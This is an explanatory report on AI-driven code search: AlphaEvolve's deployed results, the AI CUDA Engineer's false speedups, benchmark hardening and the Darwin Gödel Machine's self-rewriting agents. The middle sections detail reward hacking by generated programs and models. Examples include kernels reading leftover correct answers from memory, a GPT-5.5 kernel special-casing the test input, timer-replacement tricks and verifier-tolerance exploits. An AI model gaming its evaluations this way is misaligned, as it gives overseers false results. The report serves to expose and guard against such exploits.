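
AlphaEvolve's forerunner, FunSearch (2023), evolved single Python functions of up to 20 lines and needed millions of proposals from small language models. AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and thousands of proposals are usually enough. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the following loop.

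1. People write a starting program and mark the parts that the search may change. The program can be crude, but it has to run. They also write the evaluator, which can return more than one score.
2. The system picks a parent from a database of past programs, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and some instructions. It can vary the wording of the instructions at random, which leads to more varied proposals.
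4. A Gemini model (Gemini is Google's family of language models) reads the prompt and proposes edits, usually by giving the old lines and the new ones. In 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash made most of the proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro made occasional better ones.
5. The evaluator runs the edited program, and promising programs go into the database with their scores.

Testing one candidate can take 100 hours of computing time, so users can divide the evaluation into stages. Every candidate takes a small or easy test first, and only those that do well go on to a harder one. Suppose the full test takes 100 hours and a quick one takes one hour. If one candidate in 20 passes the quick test, 1,000 candidates need 1,000 + 50 × 100 = 6,000 hours instead of 100,000. But the quick test may reject a program that would have done well on the full one.

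The database has to keep good programs without filling up with near-copies of the best one. Its algorithm borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts candidates by some property, such as length, and keeps the best of each kind. Island models evolve several populations separately, so that one early success can't take over all of them. The white paper does not give the exact algorithm. It reports that when the experimenters turned evolution off and gave the language model only the starting program each time, results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse for the same amount of computation.

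### The Borg scheduling rule

Borg assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job, even if half of its processors are idle, and engineers call that idle capacity stranded. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that scores each available machine when a new job arrives. Borg then picks the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

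Google published the winning rule in full. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory, then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use both resources in proportion to what is free. The first two terms favour machines with more room. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8, so the rule favours the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 2 processors and 72 gigabytes free, and much of that memory could end up stranded.

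The search began with the rule Google was already using. A data-centre simulator evaluated each candidate by replaying historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. Novikov and colleagues tested the best new rule on recent workloads that had not been used in the search. It beat the existing rule, and Google rolled it out to all its data centres. Measurements after the rollout confirmed the simulator's results and showed that, on average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been in production for over a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

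Borg also limits the harm a bad rule could do, because it first finds the machines that can run a job and uses the rule only to rank them. A poor ranking would waste capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine without enough memory.

This is the best documented of Google's four original applications because it has both a separate test set and a measurement after deployment. However, Google has not published the size of the gain in the simulator, so outsiders cannot check how closely the 0.7% matches it. Nor has Google explained how it measured that figure, which matters because workloads change constantly and a gain that small would be hard to detect unless some machines kept the old rule for comparison. The white paper also leaves out who approved the change and whether the rollout was gradual.

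### The kernel used to train Gemini

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Large matrices don't fit into the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and works through them one by one. The best tile size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices, and the operations before and after. Google's engineers had handwritten a rule for choosing the tile size, and AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement.

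The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs, Google's own AI chips, instead of using a simulator. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, then used half in the search and the other half to test whether the rule worked on shapes the search had not seen. They had less need to check the kernel's answers because a candidate could change only how the kernel divided up the multiplication, not the operation itself.

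The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. These figures are consistent if the kernel previously took about 5% of the training time. Google put the rule into production, so a Gemini model helped speed up the training of later ones.

It is unclear whether the 23% comes only from shapes not used in the search. Google has not explained whether it measured the 1% in a complete training run or calculated it from the kernel's share of the work, and it describes no human review before deployment. The two accounts differ on how much engineering time the search saved. The white paper compares days of automated work with several months of effort, while the announcement compares them with weeks.

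### The TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve also edited the Verilog code that describes an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it computes. The search found a simple edit that removed some unnecessary bits.

Chip errors are much harder to fix than software errors because engineers cannot change a circuit once it is in silicon. The proposal therefore had to pass what the white paper calls "robust verification methods", and TPU designers confirmed that the edited circuit was correct. Google then added the change to the design of an upcoming TPU.

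Google has published neither the methods nor any figure for the area or power saved. The saving in the finished chip may have been zero. According to the white paper, synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into a detailed circuit later in the process, had independently found the same improvement. The case shows that a proposal from an evolutionary search can pass a chip company's normal verification, but it is poor evidence that the search improved the chip.

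### Attention code inside the compiler

The fourth application carried the greatest risk of introducing errors. Attention is the operation that lets a transformer relate each piece of a text to the others, and FlashAttention is a widely used fast version. Google's compiler, XLA, translates FlashAttention through several internal forms before the code runs on a chip. AlphaEvolve directly edited one of these forms, for one configuration of a model that Google was running at scale on graphics processors. Engineers don't normally edit this code. It exists mainly for debugging, and the compiler has already optimised it heavily.

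In this case an edit could make the program faster but incorrect, so the evaluator ran each candidate and the original code on random inputs and compared the answers. Random inputs can miss a fault that appears only for rare values, so human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper does not describe how they did this.

The attention kernel ran 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs ran 15% faster. Unlike the other three results, this one may never have reached production. The white paper does not mention deployment, and the announcement presents the speedup as a possible source of future savings. Google has published no measurement of it in use.

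### Why a readable program is easier to check

An engineer can work out how the Borg rule will treat a machine that no test included, because the formula has four terms, each with an obvious purpose. An engineer can also see that the last term would divide by zero for a job that requested no memory (m = 0), so the surrounding code has to rule that case out. A test set would reveal this problem only if it contained such a job.

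Changed weights can't be reviewed the way code can. A model tuned with evolution strategies differs from the original in billions of numbers, and most of those differences are random drift, so nobody can read through them and find the change that matters. The only practical way to learn what the new weights do is to run the model on examples, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave on other inputs.

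Google could have used deep reinforcement learning to train a neural network to do Borg's scoring. Novikov and colleagues write that they chose AlphaEvolve because the rule it produced performed better and because code is easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy than a neural network. They don't publish the performance comparison.

A later Google project does allow a direct comparison between a program and a neural network. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for the LLVM compiler. The rule decides when to inline a function, which means replacing a call to the function with a copy of its code. Done well, inlining can make the finished program smaller. LLVM already had a hand-written rule of 2,115 lines for this, and a neural network that engineers had trained about two years earlier, partly with evolution strategies. The evolved rule had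 143 lines.

The search scored each candidate by the size of one internal search application. Chen and colleagues then tested the winner on versions of that application from four consecutive months, and on more than ten other production programs. On those programs, the evolved rule gave files 8.79% smaller than the hand-written rule did, and the network gave files 8.52% smaller. People could read the evolved rule but not the network. Chen and colleagues could see, for example, that the rule strongly favours inlining a function that is called from just one place, because the separate copy of the function can then be removed. As with Borg, the design limited the damage from a bad choice. The compiler checks that inlining a function is legal before it consults the rule, so even a terrible rule would make programs larger but not incorrect.

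Reading a rule can also show that it does less than it appears to. In another Magellan experiment, on how a compiler assigns values to a processor's registers, the search settled on a rule that gives everything the same priority. It came within 0.15% of the hand-written rule's performance. An engineer who saw only the scores might have assumed that the new rule was intricate.

Evolved code does not stay readable by itself, though. Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent*, used AlphaEvolve to design policies for processor caches and sometimes got thousands of lines of changes. They used the prompt to ask for shorter code, lowered the scores of long programs and discarded any that exceeded a limit. They still had to turn on parts of the winning policy one at a time to learn which ones helped. Chen and colleagues warn that a rule with several goals might not be as short as theirs.

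### Google's uses since then

Google DeepMind's May 2026 impact report, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. The report lists several new results but none of the checks done before the programs went into production. Separate papers give some of the missing detail for two of the results.

According to the report, AlphaEvolve's compiler strategies reduced the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. This is probably Magellan's 8.79%. If so, the reduction is relative to LLVM's hand-written rule, and the files are only about 0.3% smaller than those the neural network already produced. The report does not specify whether or where Google adopted the new rule.

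The other concerns caches, the small, fast memories in a processor. When a cache is full, a replacement policy decides what to throw out. According to the impact report, AlphaEvolve did in two days what had previously taken people months. The policy comes from Gupta and colleagues, who tested it only in simulation. In one common configuration, it made the simulated processor 8.2% faster than a simple standard policy did, while the best earlier policy made it 2.9% faster than that same standard.

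To save time, the search simulated 20 million instructions from each of 11 Google workloads. The final test used 75 million instructions from the same 11 workloads. The longer test guards against policies that do well only in short runs, which was a problem in the project, but it doesn't show how a policy performs on other workloads. Gupta and colleagues also checked by hand that their final designs were realistic for hardware, since a simulator can run a policy that no one could build. In an early experiment, the search had succeeded by exploiting a flaw in the simulator.

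The report gives few details about the remaining infrastructure results. AlphaEvolve changed how Spanner, Google's large distributed database, reorganises stored data, which cut extra writes to storage by 20%. Google has not published how it tested the change on a system that has to keep customers' data intact. The report also quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a "counterintuitive yet efficient" circuit that went into the next generation of TPUs. It is unclear whether this is the 2025 edit, which the white paper called simple.

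*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) is Google's fullest account of how search leads to usable code. It deals with methods that let a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. An error could give wrong answers or weaken the encryption, so the evaluator considered a candidate's speed only after it had passed correctness and security checks.

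For one encryption scheme, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the result and compared it with the right answer. For the other, it used a hidden test set of encrypted inputs and their expected outputs. If a candidate changed the scheme's settings, the evaluator checked that they still met a standard level of security. Candidates that passed then ran on real TPUs and were scored by speed. After 24 hours on 100 chips, a central operation of the first scheme took 4 milliseconds instead of 10.

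After the tests, a programmer reviews the best program before merging it into the original library. Gorantala and colleagues would like to replace some of this work with an automatic check that the new code always does the same as the old, but they call that an unsolved research problem. The reviewer needs to know the encryption scheme as well as the code. For example, the biggest single gain came from deleting a conversion between number formats. This is safe only because the values at that point always lie between 0 and 255, which a reader could not tell from the code without knowing the scheme.

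Mathematical proof can replace part of the testing where people can state exactly what a program should do. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes language-model agents that search for programs for quantum computers. Ordinary computers can test such programs only on small cases, and today's quantum computers cannot run the large ones. The agents therefore prove in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that each program meets its specification and uses the stated amount of computing resources. Some of the resulting programs for scientific simulations improve on earlier ones by a factor of about ten. A proof covers every input, which no set of tests can do, but only for the properties in the specification, so people still have to check that they specified the right thing.

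### What customers take on

InfoQ reported in December 2025 that Google Cloud had opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers (*AlphaEvolve Enters Google Cloud as an Agentic System for Algorithm Optimization*). Google made it generally available on 9 July 2026, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) announced in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*.

Google supplies the language models, the program database and the part that builds prompts. Customers supply the starting program and the evaluator, and their computers fetch each candidate, run it and send back the score. Google Cloud stresses in its guide *Quantify the optimization target* that AlphaEvolve never runs the evaluator. This flexibility let Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for example, test candidates on its Frontier supercomputer. But the arrangement also makes customers responsible for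 safely running code that a language model has just written, and for everything the score doesn't measure.

Coolblue, a Dutch retailer, used the service to improve its 28-day demand forecasts. Its score combined accuracy over the first week with accuracy over all 28 days, and strictly penalized forecasts that were too low. The penalty reflects Coolblue's business decision to treat running out of stock as worse than having too much. Google could not have made that decision for Coolblue, and without the penalty the search would not have accounted for it.

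Scores like this can take a long time to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out the unstated constraints and the scoring that led it to valid solutions. In mathematics too, the search has exploited loosely written verifiers, a problem the next section covers.

*Reward hacking prevention*, a Google Cloud guide, advises customers to keep the scoring code where the language model can't see it, check that nothing outside the marked parts of the program has changed, and run each candidate twice on the same input to see if the answers agree. A program that finishes within microseconds has probably memorised the answer.

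The guides are less consistent about incorrect programs. *Quantify the optimization target* recommends giving any wrong candidate a failing score, however fast it is. But Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8 for correctness and the search can build on it.

A nearly correct program may be a good parent, as with the half-repaired skills that Ma and colleagues kept, but it should never be the final choice. If a customer uses the same score to choose parents and the final program, a broken program can win. Suppose the score is the share of tests passed plus the speedup. A correct program that runs 1.2 times as fast as the original scores 2.2, while one that fails a fifth of the tests and runs 1.6 times as fast scores 2.4. A customer who gives partial credit therefore needs a separate rule that the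 winner must pass every test.

Google also advises customers to fix the random seeds in their evaluators, so that the same candidate always gets the same score. This makes results easier to reproduce but not more accurate. If the evaluator always simulates the same 20 days of deliveries, a candidate can win because it happens to suit those days, and rerunning the evaluator will only produce the same inflated score. Google's guides recommend testing winners on data kept out of the search, which would expose this.

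Google Cloud's *Use case implementation guidelines* and the launch post by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius give much less guidance on the decision to deploy. The guidelines end with analysing the results and running further searches. In the launch post, the step after optimisation is to put the new algorithm directly into production. Neither includes a step for comparing the new algorithm with the one it replaces in real use, as Google did after the Borg rollout, or for deciding in advance what result would be good enough. Customers have to add these steps themselves. At the software company JetBrains, Dmitrii Batkovich, a director of engineering, says that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision."

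The launch post has accounts from 16 organisations, mostly in their own words. Several give no figure for the gain, and few explain how they measured it. Klarna, a payments company, tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models and improved the model's quality. The doubling is far too large to be a lucky measurement. The improvement in quality is harder to judge without knowing its size or whether Klarna measured it on fresh data. If all 6,000 candidates were equally good, the best score would still overstate that candidate's true quality by 3.7 standard errors on average, an effect called the winner's curse.

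## The AI CUDA Engineer and speedups that were not real

In February 2025, three months before Google announced AlphaEvolve, Sakana AI introduced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing faster code for graphics processors. Outside users soon found that some of the largest speedups came from programs that skipped the required computation, and the company withdrew its claims within days. The case shows that a search can exploit flaws in its evaluator without anyone intending it, and that an evaluator is hard to repair.

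### The claim and the correction

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, comes with CUDA kernels that experts have optimised. Sakana tried to beat them on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes the method. Language models first translate the PyTorch code for a task into a working kernel. The search then runs for ten generations of four candidates each. Before writing new kernels, the models see up to five earlier correct ones, ordered from slowest to fastest. The evaluator compares each candidate's output with PyTorch's. If the two agree within a tolerance, it calculates the speedup as PyTorch's running time divided by the candidate's.

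Sakana advertised kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* lists larger speedups of 381× for instance normalization, which rescales the numbers in each example, and 147× for multiplying lower triangular matrices, whose entries above the diagonal are all zero.

A Twitter user, @main_horse, tested the kernels and helped identify the problem. By 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, Sakana had published a statement and an apology, which Halfacree (2025) quotes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The search had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Before publishing the paper, Sakana had already thrown out results from kernels that reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

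According to the revised paper, the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases". The paper lists speedups of about 4.4× for the triangular matrices and 4.1× for instance normalization. The median speedup is 1.34× over all 250 tasks, or 1.52× over the 186 on which the best kernel at least matched PyTorch. The project page has the same medians, as expected, since a few absurd values hardly change a median. But the revised abstract still includes speedups of 50× or more for two kinds of operation, and those results turned out to have a different fault.

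### How a program that does nothing can pass

Sakana did not explain the exploit in detail, but *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common one that fits Sakana's account. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the right answer in the GPU's memory, and then runs the candidate. If the candidate reserves memory for its output but never writes to it, it may be given the same block of memory, with PyTorch's answer still inside. The evaluator then compares that answer with itself, so the candidate passes, and it runs extremely fast because it has computed nothing.

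This test checks that the right numbers are in the output when the candidate finishes, but not that the candidate put them there.

Such an exploit can arise by accident. An ordinary bug can stop a kernel from writing its output, which would normally fail the test but here earns the top score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 has this bug. An engineer who wrote one kernel for each of the 250 tasks would have a 78% chance of never producing it. A search that tries 40 kernels per task, as Sakana's did, would produce it on about ten tasks. Because no correct kernel can be as fast as one that does nothing, the faulty kernel would score highest on all ten.

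The search can also spread the bug, because it uses the fastest kernels as examples for the next generation. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) reports that in a later system, attempts that followed a successful exploit tended to inherit it.

Newer models may deliberately look for flaws in their scoring rather than find them by luck. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes many cases from this year that look "deliberate and premeditated", including some where the model explicitly discusses the scoring in its written reasoning.

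### Repairing the benchmark

Sakana also used KernelBench's tasks unchanged to keep its results comparable with earlier ones, although some of the tasks were flawed. The research organisation METR had removed 43 of the tasks for its own kernel study, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), published six days before the date on Sakana's paper.

In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (September 2025), Lange, Sun and colleagues applied similar filters to the benchmark's 200 simpler tasks. They rejected a task if its outputs all lay between −0.01 and 0.01, since rounding errors can then hide a wrong answer. They also rejected tasks whose outputs barely changed with the input and tasks whose PyTorch code was needlessly slow. The filters removed 88 tasks. Without those tasks, the average speedup from an improved version of Sakana's search fell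 from 3.13× to 1.49×.

The rejected tasks include the ones behind the claims of 50× or more. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The PyTorch code carries out the full multiplication, which takes about 137 billion operations for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Scaling each row gives the same result with about 17 million operations. The search found a kernel that did this and was 51 times as fast, but a programmer could get most of that gain by rewriting one line of the PyTorch code.

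The other task applies softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, to a list with only one number. The result is always 1, and the remaining steps apply a fixed formula to it, so the output is the same for every input. The winning kernel returned that constant and was 124 times as fast.

Both kernels give the right answer on every input, so no correctness test could reject them. The first was compared with a weak baseline, and the second's task required no computation.

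The 1.49× figure is less certain than it appears. About 60 of the 88 tasks failed only because a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the PyTorch code inefficient. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab kept some unusual or redundant operations that METR had flagged, because real code contains them too. It repaired most of the other flawed tasks and enlarged many that had finished in microseconds, where the fixed time needed to start a kernel can exceed the computation time.

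Lange and colleagues also built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several input shapes and initial states, measures running time in more than one way, and includes the backward pass that computes gradients during training. The best speedup on the forward pass was 2.5×, and gains on the backward pass were smaller. In two simple operations, kernels tuned for one input shape lost performance on others, though the kernel for a larger block from an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

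The search uses language models to screen candidate kernels before running them on a GPU. Screening raised the share of working kernels among those tested on the forward pass from 55–70% to 80–85%. The screening models were right 73–82% of the time on sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, which is accurate enough to save computing time but not to decide which kernels to use.

### The exploits of 2026

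*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If the input had the shape used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged. Otherwise it ran a correct implementation, so varying the input shapes would not have caught the shortcut. The test inputs were all between 0 and 1, so the kernel passed, with a speedup of 374×. A larger test set would help with measurement noise, but more inputs from the same range would not have exposed the shortcut, whereas a single negative number in an input of the original shape would have.

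Zhang and colleagues therefore keep the shapes fixed and multiply the original input values by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. They also correct the baseline by turning on a PyTorch setting that the standard benchmark leaves off. The setting lets recent Nvidia GPUs multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, so a kernel that used this faster mode could look like an improvement over a baseline that didn't. With both corrections, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels typically took about 14% longer than PyTorch.

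The baseline mattered more than the exploits. It alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, compared with 11.6% for the new inputs alone. Models can still produce real gains. In a 16-bit format, for which PyTorch uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on tasks that combine several operations.

Two language models then reviewed the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both flagged the same six, and people confirmed that four were exploits. None of the four exploits worked after the experimenters removed the test inputs from the prompt and generated new kernels.

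Other exploits target the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 of the kernels that agents submitted, or 14.5%. The table lists the four most common types.

| Exploit | Kernels | Share of all submissions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision, then converting the result back | 259 | 6.4 |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3 |
| Running work in a queue that the timer does not follow | 100 | 2.5 |
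| Saving answers during the correctness check and returning them during timing | 67 | 1.6 |

Comparing a kernel's speed with the limits of the hardware can catch some false speedups even when nobody knows how they were produced. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab uses the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the processor can perform at most 990 trillion per second, so the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, but this can happen at the same time. If a kernel appears to finish in less than 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* automates this check by rejecting any kernel that is more than 10% faster than its estimated limit. An exploit can still make a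 slow kernel look fast without exceeding the limit, so the study also has a language model read the code.

### Imprecise verifiers in mathematics

AlphaEvolve has produced similar false winners in mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) applied it to 67 problems, many of which involved finding an object, such as an arrangement of points, that meets certain conditions as well as possible. It rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several, but it also found objects that scored well only because the verifier was imprecise. Terence Tao described one such case on his blog in November 2025, along with another problem for which the mathematicians designed the score to prevent such exploits.

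One problem was to find polygons in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. Computers usually round decimals, so the first verifier accepted distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. The search exploited this by placing many of the points almost on top of each other. If two points are 10⁻¹² apart, their distances from any third point differ by at most 10⁻¹², so a verifier with a tolerance of 10⁻¹⁰ treats those distances as equal. Exact arithmetic fixes this by storing numbers such as fractions and square roots without rounding, so the verifier needs no tolerance.

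The other was the moving sofa problem, which is to find the largest flat shape that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. A verifier that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments can miss a collision with the wall that happens in between. To keep AlphaEvolve from exploiting such gaps, the mathematicians counted only the parts of the sofa they could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. This stricter score never gives credit for an impossible sofa. It may undervalue a good one, but that is the safer error when deciding what to accept.

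### Hardening an evaluator

Independent re-evaluation guards against faults in the original test code, because a second evaluator is unlikely to have the same memory bug. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) builds this safeguard into the benchmark by installing each kernel in real software for running language models, then measuring response times and the model's accuracy from separate processes that the kernel cannot reach. *CANN Bench* (2026), a benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, likewise requires the evaluator to control the measurement and the submitted kernel to do the measured work on the intended chip. However, a second evaluator that used the same tasks and baseline would still confirm the 51× and 124× speedups.

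Varied inputs catch programs that are correct only on the original test data. These inputs, like any test set, have to stay hidden from the search. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model told which hidden test it had failed could adjust its kernel to pass that test without fixing the underlying bug.

Varied inputs also cover only the weaknesses that someone has anticipated. One way to find others is to attack the evaluator before using it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks for agents that work in a computer terminal, and found that leading models could cheat on 323 of them (16%) when given only the task description. Their method alternates between attacking an evaluator and repairing it. This may still miss some exploits. Stanford's lab reports that new ones, often harder to detect, keep appearing after it fixes the known ones, and it recommends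 that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

Requiring a formal proof, which covers every input, would have ruled out the ReLU shortcut, because that kernel is wrong for negative numbers. The kernel that always returned a constant would still pass, because it does what its task specifies. A proof of correct output also would not confirm either kernel's speedup, which depends on the timer and the baseline as well.

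## The Darwin Gödel Machine and agents that rewrite themselves

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves a coding agent. Each new version comes from an agent editing its own code, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself. AlphaEvolve and the AI CUDA Engineer also improve programs, but the kernels and scheduling rules they produce do not write the next candidates. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and Sakana AI released DGM in May 2025 and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

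### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) described in *Gödel Machines* as a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that measures future success. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than keeping the current code and continuing to search. The proof must therefore also show that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite.

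This is about as strict as an acceptance criterion can be. If the axioms are correct, the machine never adopts a change that is worse in expectation. But it has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. As Schmidhuber points out, Gödel's incompleteness theorem means that some useful rewrites have no proof, and a machine with limited time will miss many rewrites that can be proved useful.

Almost no change to an agent built on a language model could be proved beneficial. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool, which may help or confuse an agent depending on how its model was trained and what it is working on. There are no known axioms from which to prove which it will do. The researchers therefore replaced the proof with tests on coding tasks, which give weaker evidence but can be run on any change.

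### How the search works

The search starts with one simple agent, a language model with two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views and overwrites whole files. The main experiment uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. The model's weights never change, so only the harness evolves. Each of the 80 iterations has four steps.

1. The search picks a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the starting agent.
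2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software developer.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive and attempts 50 more.

The tasks came from two benchmarks, each used in a separate run. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot of programming exercises in six languages. On SWE-bench, an agent attempted another 140 tasks if it solved more than 40% of its first 60 and ranked among the top two in the archive.

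The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children).

The first factor rises with the agent's score, most steeply around 50%. The second falls each time the agent produces a child that can still edit code. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One scores 50% and has four working children, another scores 40% and has none, and the last scores 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so the search picks them about 24%, 65% and 11% of the time. The 40% agent is the most likely parent because the 50% agent already has four working children. Every agent keeps some chance of being picked unless it solves every task.

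The agents cannot change the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the tests or o1, which decides what to try next. Because o1 sees the hidden tests for the failed task, it could have suggested building the answers into the agent. However, its instructions asked for improvements that would work in any code repository, and Zhang and colleagues found no memorised answers when they read the logs and code changes.

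### The results of 2025

On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Among open-source agents whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, the strongest was designed by hand and solved 51.0% of the same tasks. A programmer might have made many of the evolved changes. The agent learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a specific piece of text without rewriting the rest. It also tried again if its solution was empty or changed only test files. Later versions produced several solutions and had a model choose between them.

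A score near 50% on 200 tasks has a standard error of 3.5 points, so a gain of 30 points is too large to be due to chance. It is less clear how far the gain extends beyond these tasks, because the search used all 200 to compare agents and 153 of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django.

The Polyglot results illustrate how much such a gain can shrink on tasks outside the search. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 search tasks, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark of 225. If the agent again solved 19 of the original 50, it solved about 29% of the other 175. That is still twice the starting agent's score, but a gain of about 14 points instead of 24.

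The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, most of it for testing. Running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350, while running one on 60 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini, a cheaper model, cost about $5.

Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system. One had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. Another kept the archive, but the starting agent made all the changes, so agents that became better at coding could not improve the search. The third always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

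| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Starting agent makes all changes | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

Removing the archive eliminated nearly all of the gain. Without it, one bad modification becomes the basis for every later version. Self-modification mattered less, since a search in which the agent making the edits never improved still achieved almost two-thirds of the gain on SWE-bench. In the full system, 41 of 80 children could still edit code, compared with 26 of 80 when the starting agent made all the changes, which is some direct evidence that better agents are better at editing themselves.

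These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, the version without an archive and the one with a fixed editor each cost about $10,000 to run on SWE-bench, less than half as much as the full system, so running them for longer might have narrowed the gap. Second, the reduced versions and the SWE-bench experiment were not repeated. The full system was run three times on Polyglot and averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which suggests that a lead of eight or ten points is more than luck.

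The evolved harness also helped some other models. On the same 200 SWE-bench tasks, it raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the harness that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain is about three tasks out of 225 and is indistinguishable from zero, although Zhang and colleagues count both as evidence that the improvements generalise.

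Moving to a new benchmark is a harder test because the tasks are new as well. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

### Later systems

Most of the successors keep the archive but change how the search uses it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), from KAUST, judges a parent by its descendants' performance instead of its own. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces the name to the biologist Julian Huxley's notion of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), one HGM agent running on GPT-5 solved 57.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, matching the best human-designed agents.

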